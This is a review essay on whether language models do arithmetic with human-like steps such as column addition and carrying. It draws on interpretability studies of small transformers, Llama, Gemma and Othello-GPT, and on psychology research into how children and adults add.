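However, none of this shows that a model stores the carry. A table of all 10,000 sums would give the right answers without a carry, and so would a good estimate combined with the exact last digit. A model also doesn't have to work from right to left. Whether a column receives a carry depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to nine. If those digits add up to ten or more, the column receives a carry. A network could check this for every column at once.

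The argument applies to every correct method, so it isn't evidence for which one a model uses. It is more useful for choosing experiments, such as comparing sums that differ only in whether there is a carry, or testing long chains of carries, where a method that uses too few columns will fail.

### Transformers trained only to add

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, set out "what any algorithm must do if it is to perform addition correctly". They list three basic operations on the two digits in a column: add them and keep only the last digit of the total, check whether the total is ten or more, and check whether it is exactly nine. "Any" is too strong, since a table of answers could give correct sums without these operations. But the list gave them specific operations to look for in a small transformer with one layer and three attention heads, trained on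 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums.

The network received each digit as a separate token and wrote its answers from left to right, so Quirke and Barez say that it "can't use the human process" of starting with the units. Just before it wrote a digit, its three heads read three neighbouring columns. For the thousands digit, one head added the thousands column while the other two checked the hundreds and tens for carries. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average and measured the network's loss, a score that rises as its predictions get worse. On sums without carries, replacing the output of the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while replacing that of either other head raised it only to 0.08.

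A network that sees only three columns shouldn't be able to handle a carry that starts further away. In 445 + 555, the carry starts in the units and passes through two columns with raw sums of nine before it reaches the thousands. Quirke and Barez predicted that the network would fail on such sums, and it did, although it could handle shorter chains of carries, as in 45 + 55. This is probably the best evidence for the view that human strategies are useful, because a hypothesis based on columns and carries predicted which sums the network would get wrong.

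The last step of their account is less certain because they did not test it. They suggest that the MLP layer has memorised the right digit for each of the 60 possible combinations of results from the three heads. If they are right, the network finds carries much as a person would and then looks up the answer digit in a table.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, went on to train 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, mostly with two or three layers. They made long chains of carries far more common in the training data than they would be by chance. As a result, 29 of the networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. A simple yes-or-no carry for each column could not explain this accuracy, so the researchers proposed a carry with a third possible value, "uncertain", for columns with a raw sum of nine. For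 555 + 448 = 1003, this gives:

| Column | Raw sum | Carry, judged from this column alone | Carry, once the columns to the right are included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 9 | Uncertain | 1 |
| Tens | 9 | Uncertain | 1 |
| Units | 13 | 1 | 1 |

This method can work from left to right. The hundreds and tens are uncertain until the units determine both. It always gives the right answer, but schools don't normally teach it.

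Quirke and colleagues found the same set of components in all 27 accurate networks that could add. In four of them, they used activation patching to change only the carry that decided a digit. That digit changed as predicted, while matched replacements that left the carry the same had no such effect. In one five-digit network, they kept only the 48 components they had identified as useful, out of 152, and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept a random 48 components instead. In a harsher test, they replaced the outputs outside the useful set with values from different problems, and the network kept 62%.

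The researchers say that they worked out this algorithm from the trained networks and did not start with it, but two of its ingredients, the column sum and the simple carry, were already in the 2023 paper. The human strategy was partly right, since the networks did use both, but the researchers had to give up the right-to-left order and add a third value for the carry.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found something closer to the school method in a different kind of transformer, which produces all the answer digits at once. A two-layer version learned to add numbers perfectly when their sum was below 1,000. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates sums of ten or more from smaller ones, with nine as a special case. In the second layer, the attention heads determine which columns need a carry, and the MLP neurons add it.

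When Kruthoff switched off the MLP neurons in the second layer, the network still got at least 90% of the digits right in sums without a carry. But when only the hundreds digit needed a carry, the network got that digit right 14% of the time. In the other 86% of cases the digit was one too low, as it would be if the carry had not been added.

But these networks learned less than a child who has mastered column addition. After training on three-digit sums, they got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. Adding just 100 six-digit examples to the training data brought them close to perfect, and Kruthoff found the same carrying steps in the improved network. The network could apparently reuse its method for longer numbers, but only after training on a few examples.

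### Whether small networks are a guide to large ones

All of these networks did only arithmetic, and a general language model may not learn the same method. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "we make no transfer claim" and noting that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds differently. Their networks also had ideal conditions for learning to carry, which ordinary text does not provide. Every digit had its own token, and much of the training data contained carry chains that would otherwise be rare.

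Even a network trained only on addition doesn't always learn to carry. Kruthoff's one-layer networks never grouped sums by whether a column needed a carry, and they never became perfectly accurate. The small networks therefore show only that a transformer can learn column sums and carries from examples alone. That is a reason to look for these steps in a language model, but it gives little indication of how likely they are to be there.

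Kruthoff looked for signs of column addition in three language models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters. On four-digit sums, Alpaca was 33% accurate, Llemma 87% and Zephyr 85%. All three have attention heads that line up matching digits of the two numbers, and switching off two of these heads in Llemma lowered its accuracy to 30%. This is weak evidence for column addition, because almost any method has to bring the two numbers together. More interestingly, in layer 25 of Llemma, the activations for one answer digit were grouped by whether the column needed a carry, not by the column's total. Carrying errors also made up 64% of Llemma's mistakes and 74% of Zephyr's.

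Kruthoff calls these findings only "suggestive evidence", which seems right, since showing that a model uses a carry would require intervening on the carry itself. But they suggest that how a model tokenizes numbers could matter. Alpaca is a version of the first Llama model, which has a separate token for each digit, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found their bag of heuristics in models that represent a number like 226 as a single token.

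### Four stages in Llama 3

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for four human-like stages in Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024), which solved 97% of sums of numbers with up to six digits. The stages were based on how people add step by step, which is to take in the problem, work out sums and carries, arrive at the digits of the result and write them down. For the first three stages, Yan trained probes on the activations of each of the model's 32 layers at the last token before the answer. For the fourth, Yan read off the model's top prediction at each layer.

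| Stage | What Yan looked for | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the problem | Whether the larger number comes first, comes second or equals the other | Almost perfect by layer 14, even on four-digit numbers after training on two-digit ones |
| Calculation | The total, out of ten neighbouring values such as 500 to 509, and whether each column produced a carry | Almost perfect by about layer 19 |
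| Digits of the result | The hundreds, tens and units digits of the answer | High accuracy only after about layers 25 to 28 |
| Output | The correct answer as the model's best guess | First appeared between layers 23 and 31 |

Yan sees a resemblance to the way people break a sum into steps, but almost any method would fit a description this general. For example, a model that combined an estimate with the exact last digit would also have to take in the problem, calculate and produce an answer.

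The more detailed results fit column addition rather badly. A person who adds in columns finds the digits one at a time and has the total only at the end. In Llama, probes could detect the total about as early as the carries, and well before the individual digits. The model might compute the total first and separate it into digits later, or it might represent the digits earlier in a form the probes could not detect.

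It is also unclear what the carry probes detected. Llama 3 8B copies both numbers to the last position, so a probe there could compute the carry from them even if the model never did. Yan compared the probes' accuracy with chance (50%), but comparing it with that of probes trained on the digits alone would have been more informative. Yan acknowledges that probes cannot show whether the model uses the information they detect, and leaves experiments that change the activations to future work.

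### Describing a model by the problem it solves

The rules of column addition might still help to explain what a language model does even if no part of the model stores a carry. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) make a general argument of this kind in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*. They ask whether human thought depends on symbolic systems such as logic and grammar, which combine symbols according to exact rules.

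Their argument uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations the system uses, and the implementation level describes how the system physically carries them out. For example, someone can explain bird flight through aerodynamics or through feathers and muscles, and the two explanations don't compete.

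Griffiths and colleagues point out that neural networks now do things that researchers once took as signs of symbols in the mind, such as producing sentences with structures they have never seen. They therefore think these abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level, even in people. But the networks learned these abilities from the products of symbolic systems, including language, computer code and mathematics. Knowing which symbolic system a network approximates can explain much of its behaviour, even if its internal steps look nothing like that system's rules.

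The column rule for addition can be informative even if it doesn't describe the network's parts. It shows which digits of the problem each digit of the answer depends on, and therefore which sums are likely to expose a shortcut.

The argument gives less support to psychologists' models than it may seem to. Retrieval, counting, decomposition and column addition solve the same problem and give 95 for 36 + 59, so they don't differ at the computational level. Their steps differ, but those belong to the algorithmic level, where Griffiths and colleagues ask for new kinds of evidence. A researcher could accept the whole argument and use the rules of arithmetic to design experiments without consulting any study of how people add.

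### Teaching models the way people learn

Another reason to expect human-like steps is that language models learn from text written by people, including textbooks and worked examples. But Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe carrying without using it to add, so a model may learn to explain a method without learning to follow it. Controlling the training text gives researchers a better test of whether models learn human-like steps from it.

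In an early attempt, Muffo, Cocco and Bertino trained a small version of GPT-2 (2019) to add "as children learn at school" (*Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition*, 2023). The model learned to write each number as units, tens, hundreds and so on, and then to add matching places. It solved 73% of five-digit sums, while the same model trained only on problems and answers solved none. Much of this gain came from separating the digits, because a version that wrote the numbers with spaces between the digits reached 58%. The written steps did not include the carry, so the model had to handle it internally. When Muffo and colleagues put four examples of the method in a prompt for GPT-3 (2020), without further training, its accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 100% to 3%.

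Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, tested several human strategies on small transformers. A one-layer network solved none of the multiplications of two five-digit numbers. With written steps it solved 80%, and when it also wrote its answers starting with the units digit it solved 99.6%. In long division, where people start from the highest digit, starting with the units digit lowered a deeper network's accuracy from 65% to 30%.

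Qiu and colleagues suggest that transformers and people may share cognitive processes in arithmetic. A simpler explanation is that a digit is easier to write after the digits it depends on. This follows from the arithmetic, so it would be true for both people and networks even if they had nothing else in common.

Teaching simpler skills first is not enough if the written steps are too hard. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a staged course that taught a network simpler skills before long division. The network solved only 4% of divisions when the written steps required it to estimate with several digits at once, but 56–60% after the same kind of course with steps that dealt with one digit at a time.

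Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, examined the internals of a model that had learned GASING, a classroom method for doing arithmetic from left to right. They trained the model, which has 86 million parameters, on 90,000 worked problems in Indonesian. To add 36 and 59 with this method, a pupil first adds 3 and 5 and writes 8. The units add up to 15, so the pupil changes the 8 to 9 and writes 5 after it, giving 95. The method suits a language model, which also writes from left to right, because the model can correct earlier digits in its working before it gives the final answer.

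The model seems to have learned the order of the steps before it could do the calculations. Lumbantobing and Situngkir blocked its access to different parts of its written working while its accuracy was still below 10%. Even then, blocking a part that the next step needed did more harm than blocking an irrelevant part. Most of the remaining errors were in single-digit calculations. As the model got better at these, its accuracy rose to about 60% and finally to over 80% on new problems across all four operations.

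This is some of the clearest evidence that human teaching can produce human-like steps, at least in what a model writes. Lumbantobing and Situngkir also compare the later improvement to mental arithmetic, where people recall simple results without working them out. That comparison is weaker, because children often count before they can recall 6 + 9, but the procedure behind the training text adds two digits in a single step. The model may just have become better at these facts, without replacing a slower method. The researchers compared the model with larger language models, not with the same network trained on another written method, so it is hard to say how much of its success is due to GASING.

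Other networks learn the digits of a sum in a different order from the one taught in school. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000. The networks learned the highest digit of the answer first and the units last, even when the researchers wrote the answers with the units first, which should have favoured the school method.

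Zhao and colleagues attribute this order to which digits are easier to predict from the training data. A large hundreds digit in one of the numbers makes a large total more likely, so it helps predict the highest digit of the answer. A single units digit doesn't help predict the last digit of the answer unless the network also uses the other three units digits. When the researchers replaced the highest digit of each answer with a random one, the networks failed to learn the lower digits at all. But Qiu and colleagues found that a one-layer network adding two numbers learned the units digit early, so the order seems to depend on the task and the network.

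When a network does learn in a human-like order, teaching may not be the cause. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026), a robot's network learned to count from one to four before it mastered larger numbers, under all three teaching orders tested. Small numbers take fewer steps to count and were more common in its training data. A language model could likewise learn easy sums before hard ones, as a child does, without having picked up anything from the way people teach.

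## The view that human models belong among several rivals

The first two views give human strategies a special role, either as a source of error or as the natural place to start. On the third view, a human strategy is one hypothesis among several, and researchers should look for experiments for which the hypotheses predict different results. Its proponents worry about two opposite mistakes. One is to attribute a human step to a network that doesn't take it, such as a carry that was computed by the probe rather than the network. The other is to decide that a model can't really add because it doesn't add as people do.

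Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call the first mistake anthropomorphic bias and the second anthropocentric bias. They think researchers guard much more carefully against the first. Psychologists who study people know that someone can have an ability and still fail a test of it, or pass the test without having the ability. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who study language models readily conclude from a failure that the ability is missing, but rarely conclude from a success that it is there.

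### Two ways to underrate a model

Millière and Rathkopf divide anthropocentric bias into two kinds. One is "auxiliary oversight", which means overlooking the possibility that a model failed for some reason other than lacking the ability. A nervous student may know how to add and still fail an exam. A language model might fail because the task makes an extra demand, because it does too little computation before answering, or because another process in the network interferes.

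Arithmetic provides examples of all three. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but failed almost every time when Muffo and colleagues had it write out the units and tens, so the extra demand was the written format. A model that must answer a hard problem immediately is like a person without pen and paper, and may succeed once it can write a chain of thought. Interference occurred in the tiny transformer that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Memorised answers from its training still spoiled its performance on new sums after it had formed its general method.

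Llama 3.1 8B (2024) often fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. For *Arithmetic in the Wild*, researchers examined what the model had computed before it gave a wrong answer by copying the relevant activations into an ordinary addition problem. In 63% of these attempts, Llama then gave the correct sum, which for the October question is 10 + 20 = 30. So the model had often added correctly but failed to convert 30 to June.

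It is fair to conclude from Llama's wrong month that it is unreliable at calendar questions, which require converting the sum into a month, but not that it cannot add 10 and 20. Whether a difficulty is "auxiliary" therefore depends on which ability the researcher wants to measure. Defenders of a model could also excuse any failure by calling its cause auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers should be able to isolate the working mechanism from whatever interferes with it, as the experiment with Llama did at least in part.

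The second kind of bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a method must lack generality because it differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a language model that learns a general algorithm for addition, but not the one people use. They argue that such a model can add, and might even add better than people. In an earlier version of the article, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) contrast this model with one that relies on a giant table of memorised sums and could not solve a sum missing from the table.

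By this standard, whether a model has a carrying step does not show whether it can add. Kruthoff's networks had one, yet they could rarely add numbers longer than those they had trained on. Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) may have no carrying step, but only tests on longer numbers would show how general its method is. A model that relies on memorised sums may still be able to add, because people also use memorised single-digit sums when they add long numbers.

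The argument is philosophical and its adding model is imaginary, so it doesn't establish how often researchers make either mistake. In the research on addition, the closest claim to mechanistic chauvinism is that a circuit without a carry cannot fully explain how a model adds. This is a doubt about the circuit, not about whether the model can add.

Millière and Rathkopf also consider the objection that human thought may be the right standard for language models, since these models learn from text that people wrote. They accept that research on language models presumably has to start from human abilities. But they would use those abilities only as a template for the search, and would expect researchers to revise it as they learn more, possibly until it no longer looks human. (Networks can resemble people without learning from human text. Some vision networks, for example, develop units that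 respond to particular numbers of objects.) Millière and Rathkopf also warn of the opposite risk in interpretability research, that a feature researchers can interpret may do very little.

### The same answer by different procedures

Griffiths and colleagues used Marr's three levels of explanation to argue that the rules of arithmetic can help explain a network that doesn't follow them internally. The same levels also show how little a correct answer reveals about the method behind it. For 36 + 59, a person who adds in columns and a model that works like Claude 3.5 Haiku compare as follows:

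| Level | Person adding in columns | Model using an estimate and a last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what the system computes | The sum, 95 | The sum, 95 |
| Algorithmic: the procedure | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | "About 92" and "ends in 5", so 95 |
| Implementation: the hardware | Brain cells | Computer chips |

The two agree at the first level and differ at the second. They would still differ at the second if they gave the same answer to every sum, because many procedures can compute the same function. So no number of correct answers can show that a model adds in columns. Evidence about the procedure has to come from other sources, such as the intermediate results or the kinds of mistake the system makes.

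Millière and Rathkopf think comparisons between people and language models should stay at the computational and algorithmic levels. If a human ability required a biological brain, no experiment could show that a language model had that ability.

The line between algorithm and implementation isn't always obvious. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 could be a step in a procedure, or one of many small parts that carry out a step together. A researcher who describes Haiku's method in general terms, as "work out the last digit and combine it with the size", can make it sound much like column addition. In more detail, the two methods have little in common. Researchers who claim that a model does or doesn't add like a person should therefore state how detailed their comparison is.

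### What an average can hide

Psychologists have mistaken several methods for one. For about 15 years, many believed that first and second graders solve small additions by always counting up from the larger number. This is called the min model because the number of steps equals the smaller number, or minimum. It predicts that solution times rise linearly with the smaller number. Solution times fit this prediction among children in Europe and North America, in both standard and special education.

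Siegler (1988) wrote, "Despite all this support, the min model is wrong," in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, which summarises a study from the year before. Siegler had timed young children's additions, as earlier researchers did, but had also asked the children how they solved them. Averaged over all trials, the times again fitted the min model. But the children reported five strategies, and most used at least three. They said they had counted up from the larger number, as the model assumes, on only 36% of trials.

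The solution times supported the children's reports. On trials where the children reported counting up from the larger number, the min model explained 86% of the variation in those times, but it explained less than 40% for every other strategy they reported.

A made-up example shows how a strategy that children use on about a third of trials can appear to explain all of them. Suppose that counting up takes 1 second plus another second for each step, and that every other strategy takes 3 seconds whatever the numbers are. If the smaller number is m and children count up on 36% of trials, then:

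- average time = 0.36 × (1 + m) + 0.64 × 3 = 2.28 + 0.36m

This is a perfect straight line, as the min model predicts, even though nobody counted up on 64% of trials. The real data were messier, partly because children chose their strategy to suit the problem. They counted up from the larger number more often for 9 + 1, where it saves nine steps, than for 5 + 5, where it saves five.

Averaging could mislead circuit researchers in the same way. To find a circuit, they usually measure how much each component matters on many prompts and take the average. Suppose patching one component changes the score of the right answer by 1 on 36 prompts out of 100 and has no effect on the others. Its average effect is 0.36, the same as if patching it changed the score by 0.36 on every prompt. If a model used one method for some sums and another for the rest, an averaged circuit would contain parts of both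 and look like a single method that the model never uses.

Some evidence supports this worry. *Arithmetic in the Wild* traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. When the researchers switched off all the other neurons in that layer, accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%. But the new errors came mostly from sums in which both numbers were large, so the 28 neurons account for addition of small numbers better than addition of large ones. An average over all the sums would not have shown this.

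Siegler solved this by sorting the trials by strategy before analysing them. Researchers can't rely on a language model's own account to identify its strategy, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1 showed. Children's reports can also be wrong. In a later study, Siegler heard some four- and five-year-olds count aloud from the larger number and then say they had counted from one. In the study of the min model, however, Siegler also had solution times, which would not have differed so clearly between reported strategies if the reports had been mostly wrong.

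Researchers could do something similar by sorting sums by whether they need a carry, how large the numbers are, or which neurons matter for them. They would then need to check that the groups also differ in some other way, such as in their errors. Nikankin and colleagues did part of this by taking one problem at a time and switching off the neurons whose rules covered it. Researchers need averages less than psychologists do because they can rerun a model on the same sum as often as they like, changing one thing each time.

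### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The best-known case of a human picture leading researchers slightly astray comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. They gave it neither the rules nor the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

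To test whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that most people would picture the board this way. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27–29% error on a network with random weights. More flexible, nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

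In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty". They chose these labels because Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

| What the probe had to tell apart | Type of probe | Highest accuracy in any layer |
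|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The model represented the board in a simple form all along. To see why the first linear probes missed it, let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and –1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and –1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, where +1 means black. A linear probe can only compute something like b + um + vt, with fixed weights b, u and v, and the result must be positive for black and negative for white. The disc is black when m = t = 1 or m = t = –1. The results for these two cases add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The results for the two white cases also add up to 2b, so b must also be negative, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, which is probably why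 it succeeded. The remaining accuracy of the linear probes comes at least partly from empty squares, which are easy to recognise from the list of moves.

Both teams also tested whether the network uses its record of the board. They changed the activations for one disc so that it switched sides, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. With the activations unchanged, the predictions had about 2.7 errors per position. Li and colleagues reduced this to 0.12 with a method that relied on the nonlinear probes. Nanda and colleagues reduced it to 0.10 just by pushing the activations in the direction of "mine". Li and colleagues were therefore right that the network keeps a record of the board and uses it to choose moves, but they were wrong about the record's form, and the success of their intervention did not reveal this mistake.

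"Mine" and "yours" are human concepts just as "black" and "white" are, and a player would find them equally natural, so this case is not simply a warning against human concepts. Li and colleagues took a spectator's point of view, while the network's task was closer to a player's. They could have found the better labels by asking what a system needs to know to predict a legal move, which is a question at Marr's computational level.

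Othello-GPT may also use more than one method. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing its record of the board still changed its moves in these positions, so it was still using the record. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler circuit may work alongside it when few squares are empty. As with Siegler's children, an average over whole games could easily have hidden this.

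### A rhyme that the model planned

The Othello researchers started from a human picture. Anthropic's researchers made the opposite mistake by expecting too little of the model when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Because language models write one word at a time, the researchers guessed that the model would write the second line without much forethought and look for a rhyme only at the end.

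Lindsey and colleagues instead found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line. To test whether these features affected what the model wrote, they suppressed the one for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they switched on a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". In this respect the model was more like a poet who chooses the rhyme first than the researchers had expected.

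A rule against human-like hypotheses would have made this discovery less likely. The researchers corrected their view through an experiment for which the planning and improvising hypotheses predicted different results. If the model had chosen its rhyme only at the end of the line, changing a feature at the start should not have changed the words in between.

### Adding months in base ten

Researchers can also take a wrong hypothesis from other neural networks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama 3.1 8B seems to work out the month six months after August by doing ordinary addition, 8 + 6 = 14, and then turning 14 into February. Researchers had reason to expect it to move half a turn around a circle of twelve months instead, because language models represent months and weekdays as points on circles, and small transformers that learn to add on a circle also use circular representations.

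The two procedures give the same final answer, so the researchers needed an intermediate result that only one of them requires. A model that moves around the circle never has to represent 14, but one that adds first does. The researchers trained an alignment map for each task to find where the model keeps the starting month, the number of months to add and the result. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could control the starting month and the number to add separately, with more than 95% accuracy. Just after it, control over the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could control the result instead. The model therefore combines its inputs at about this point. But the researchers could not reliably find the circle of months for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

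The researchers then moved activations between the two kinds of problem. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied the result of the question about August into an addition problem, it answered 14. Llama also distinguished between sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15, which both give March. It gave the predicted number in over 60% of these tests, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month.

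This is strong evidence against the simple version of the circle hypothesis, but it is less complete as an account of what Llama does. More than a third of the transfers into addition problems may have failed, and the researchers did not investigate how the model turns 14 into February. They could steer its answers about months with Fourier features found in plain addition, but only by making those features ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that something else also influences the answer.

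Here the hypothesis from small networks was the misleading one, and a researcher who started from how people count months might have found the answer sooner.

### How far a few cases can go

The original hypotheses in these three cases came, respectively, from a human way of seeing a game, a low opinion of what language models can do, and research on other networks. Only the first was a human model, and its correction was another human concept. This fits the third view better than the other two. If wrong hypotheses can come from any of these sources, avoiding human strategies would not protect researchers from error.

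But three cases can't show how often each kind of hypothesis fails. They became well known because their results were surprising, and nobody has counted the human-inspired hypotheses that passed their first test with little attention. To compare the sources of hypotheses, a researcher would have to record predictions before each experiment and include the unsurprising successes. The cases also differ greatly. Othello-GPT is a small network trained on only one game, the rhyming study covers one commercial model from 2024, and the paper on months covers only Llama 3.1 8B and warns that its findings may not apply to other models.

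That warning seems justified. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied addition and subtraction in Gemma 4 12B (2026), a newer model that writes numbers one digit at a time. The paper identified 22 directions in the model's activations that together largely control the answer. Using only the 11 directions most closely related to Fourier features recovered 23% of the effect. The corresponding figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 84%. A researcher who assumed from the work on Llama that language models add mainly with Fourier features would have missed most of what controls the answer in Gemma.

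Juan and colleagues also show what testing several rivals at once can look like. They asked whether Gemma represents 52 in the same way when it reads "17 + 35" as text and when it sees a subtraction such as 91 – 39 in a picture. There were three possibilities, each of which predicted a different result:

- **The same directions.** A change that works for text should work for pictures without any adjustment. It recovered only 53% of the effect when the operation stayed the same.
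- **The same arrangement, turned around.** The change should work after the researchers rotate and rescale it. This raised the figure to 91%, while a random rotation failed.
- **Only the same output.** The similarity should disappear once the researchers remove the directions that determine the next digit. It didn't, because the other directions still contained the number.

The next step used these other directions to swap the hidden information between answers that began with the same digit, such as 52 and 57. The swap left the 5 in place but changed the digit after it as predicted in 78% of cases. Gemma therefore seems to have the whole answer ready before it writes the first digit. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, showed the same pattern. None of the three possibilities concerned how the model adds, however, so columns, dials, and an estimate with an exact last digit could each still explain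 how Gemma reaches 52.

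## How far psychologists agree on how adults add

Before using a human strategy to study a network, a researcher should know how sure psychologists are that people use it. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about how adults solve even easy sums, such as 3 + 4. Most think adults recall the answer, but some think adults count so fast that they don't notice.

### Why adults seemed to retrieve

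The argument goes back to an experiment by Groen and Parkman (1972), which Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) review in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*. First graders solved sums up to 5 + 4 by pressing a button for the answer. They took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit of the smaller number, as expected if they started from the larger number and counted up. The exceptions were "ties" such as 3 + 3, which the children solved quickly whatever their size.

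Adults' times rose by only 20 ms per unit. Counting at that rate would mean counting 50 numbers a second, which seemed impossible, so Groen and Parkman concluded that adults normally retrieve the answer from memory. They suggested that adults go back to counting on about 5% of trials, when retrieval fails. If adults count as slowly as first graders on those trials, the average rises by 0.05 × 410 ms, or about 20 ms per unit, which matches the data.

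But the problem-size effect remains when researchers analyze only the sums that adults say they retrieved. It isn't obvious why a larger answer should take longer to recall, so psychologists looked for an explanation in how memory stores sums.

Ashcraft and Battaglia (1978) proposed that people search a mental table of addition facts, starting at 0 + 0 and moving outward. The square of the sum predicted participants' response times better than the sum itself did, so they supposed that the search slows down as it goes on. Barrouillet and Thevenot object that only 12 people took part, and that the sum and its square were so closely correlated (0.97) that the experiment could hardly separate their effects.

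Siegler and Shrager (1984) instead based their theory on how children learn sums. As Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) explain in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, the theory holds that every answer a child gives strengthens the link between the sum and that answer, even if it is wrong. Children rarely miscount 4 + 1, so it becomes linked almost entirely to 5. They miscount 4 + 5 more often, so it also becomes linked to several wrong answers. A child retrieves an answer if its link is strong enough compared with the others, and otherwise counts. Later researchers used the same idea to explain why adults are slower to recall the answers to larger sums. Children also see larger sums less often in their textbooks, which could further weaken the links.

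Campbell's network-interference model (1995) puts the delay in the competition between stored sums. Chen and Campbell (2017) describe it in *“Compacted” procedures for adults' simple addition*. When a person sees 3 + 4, other stored sums become active too, depending on how much they resemble it. They suppress one another until one of them wins. Two sums are similar if they share a number, as 3 + 4 and 3 + 5 do, or if their answers are close in size. For a larger answer L and a smaller answer S, the model measures closeness in size as:

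- similarity = log(L / (L – S))

This gives log 6 for the answers 5 and 6, and log 16 for 15 and 16, about 1.5 times as much. Neighbouring answers therefore become harder to tell apart as they grow, so people take longer to select the right one. On this account, people can be slower on larger sums without counting.

### The case for very fast counting

Barrouillet and Thevenot reopened the question with data from 91 French students, who had solved each of the 16 problems from 1 + 1 to 4 + 4 six times. When ties such as 2 + 2 were left out, the students took about 20 ms longer for each increase of 1 in the answer. This nearly straight-line pattern was hard to explain by how often people meet each problem. In research on reading, people recognise words only about 15 ms faster than others that are 50 times less common. The students took 95 ms longer on 2 + 4 than on 2 + 1, although both must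 be very familiar. The comparison is loose, because recognising a word is a different task from adding.

The students also differed widely. Only 15 of the 91 showed no real effect of size, while 44 slowed down as either number grew. If Barrouillet and Thevenot are right about what the effect means, fewer than a fifth of these students relied on retrieval for the easiest sums.

The 2013 study tested only very small sums and did not ask students how they solved them. Uittenhove and colleagues therefore gave 90 students in Geneva all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each. A week later, the students solved every sum once more and said how they had done it. The main analysis covered 51 students who said they had retrieved nearly all the answers up to 10, and it included only the sums each student reported retrieving.

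| Sums with answers up to 10 | Example | Extra time per unit of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two different numbers, neither above 4 | 3 + 4 | 47 ms |
| Two different numbers, at least one above 4, neither of them 1 | 2 + 6 | –5 ms (no reliable effect) |
| 1 and a number above 4 | 7 + 1 | 7 ms |
| Ties | 3 + 3 | 8 ms |

Memory theories do not predict this. The sums in the first row are the ones children learn first and practise most, so they should be the easiest to recall and show the smallest effect. Students with less working memory, the capacity to hold and process information for a short time, also had a steeper slope on these sums, but not on the other kinds.

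Uittenhove and colleagues suggest that people solve the sums in the first row with a counting routine that has become automatic. For 3 + 2, a person represents three items and matches them to 1, 2 and 3, then represents two more and matches them to 4 and 5. Each step takes about 45 ms, and the person notices only the result. The routine stops working when either number is above 4, because people can attend to only about four items at once. For larger numbers they need another method, often retrieval.

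### What Chen and Campbell dispute

Chen and Campbell doubt that there is a break at 4. When they left out sums containing a 1, response times rose steadily by about 45 ms for each increase of 1 in the answer from 5 to 8, even though some of these sums, such as 2 + 6 and 3 + 5, contain a number above 4. Times then fell for answers of 9 and 10. They think that people know sums that equal 10 especially well, and that sums that equal 9 may benefit from being close to them.

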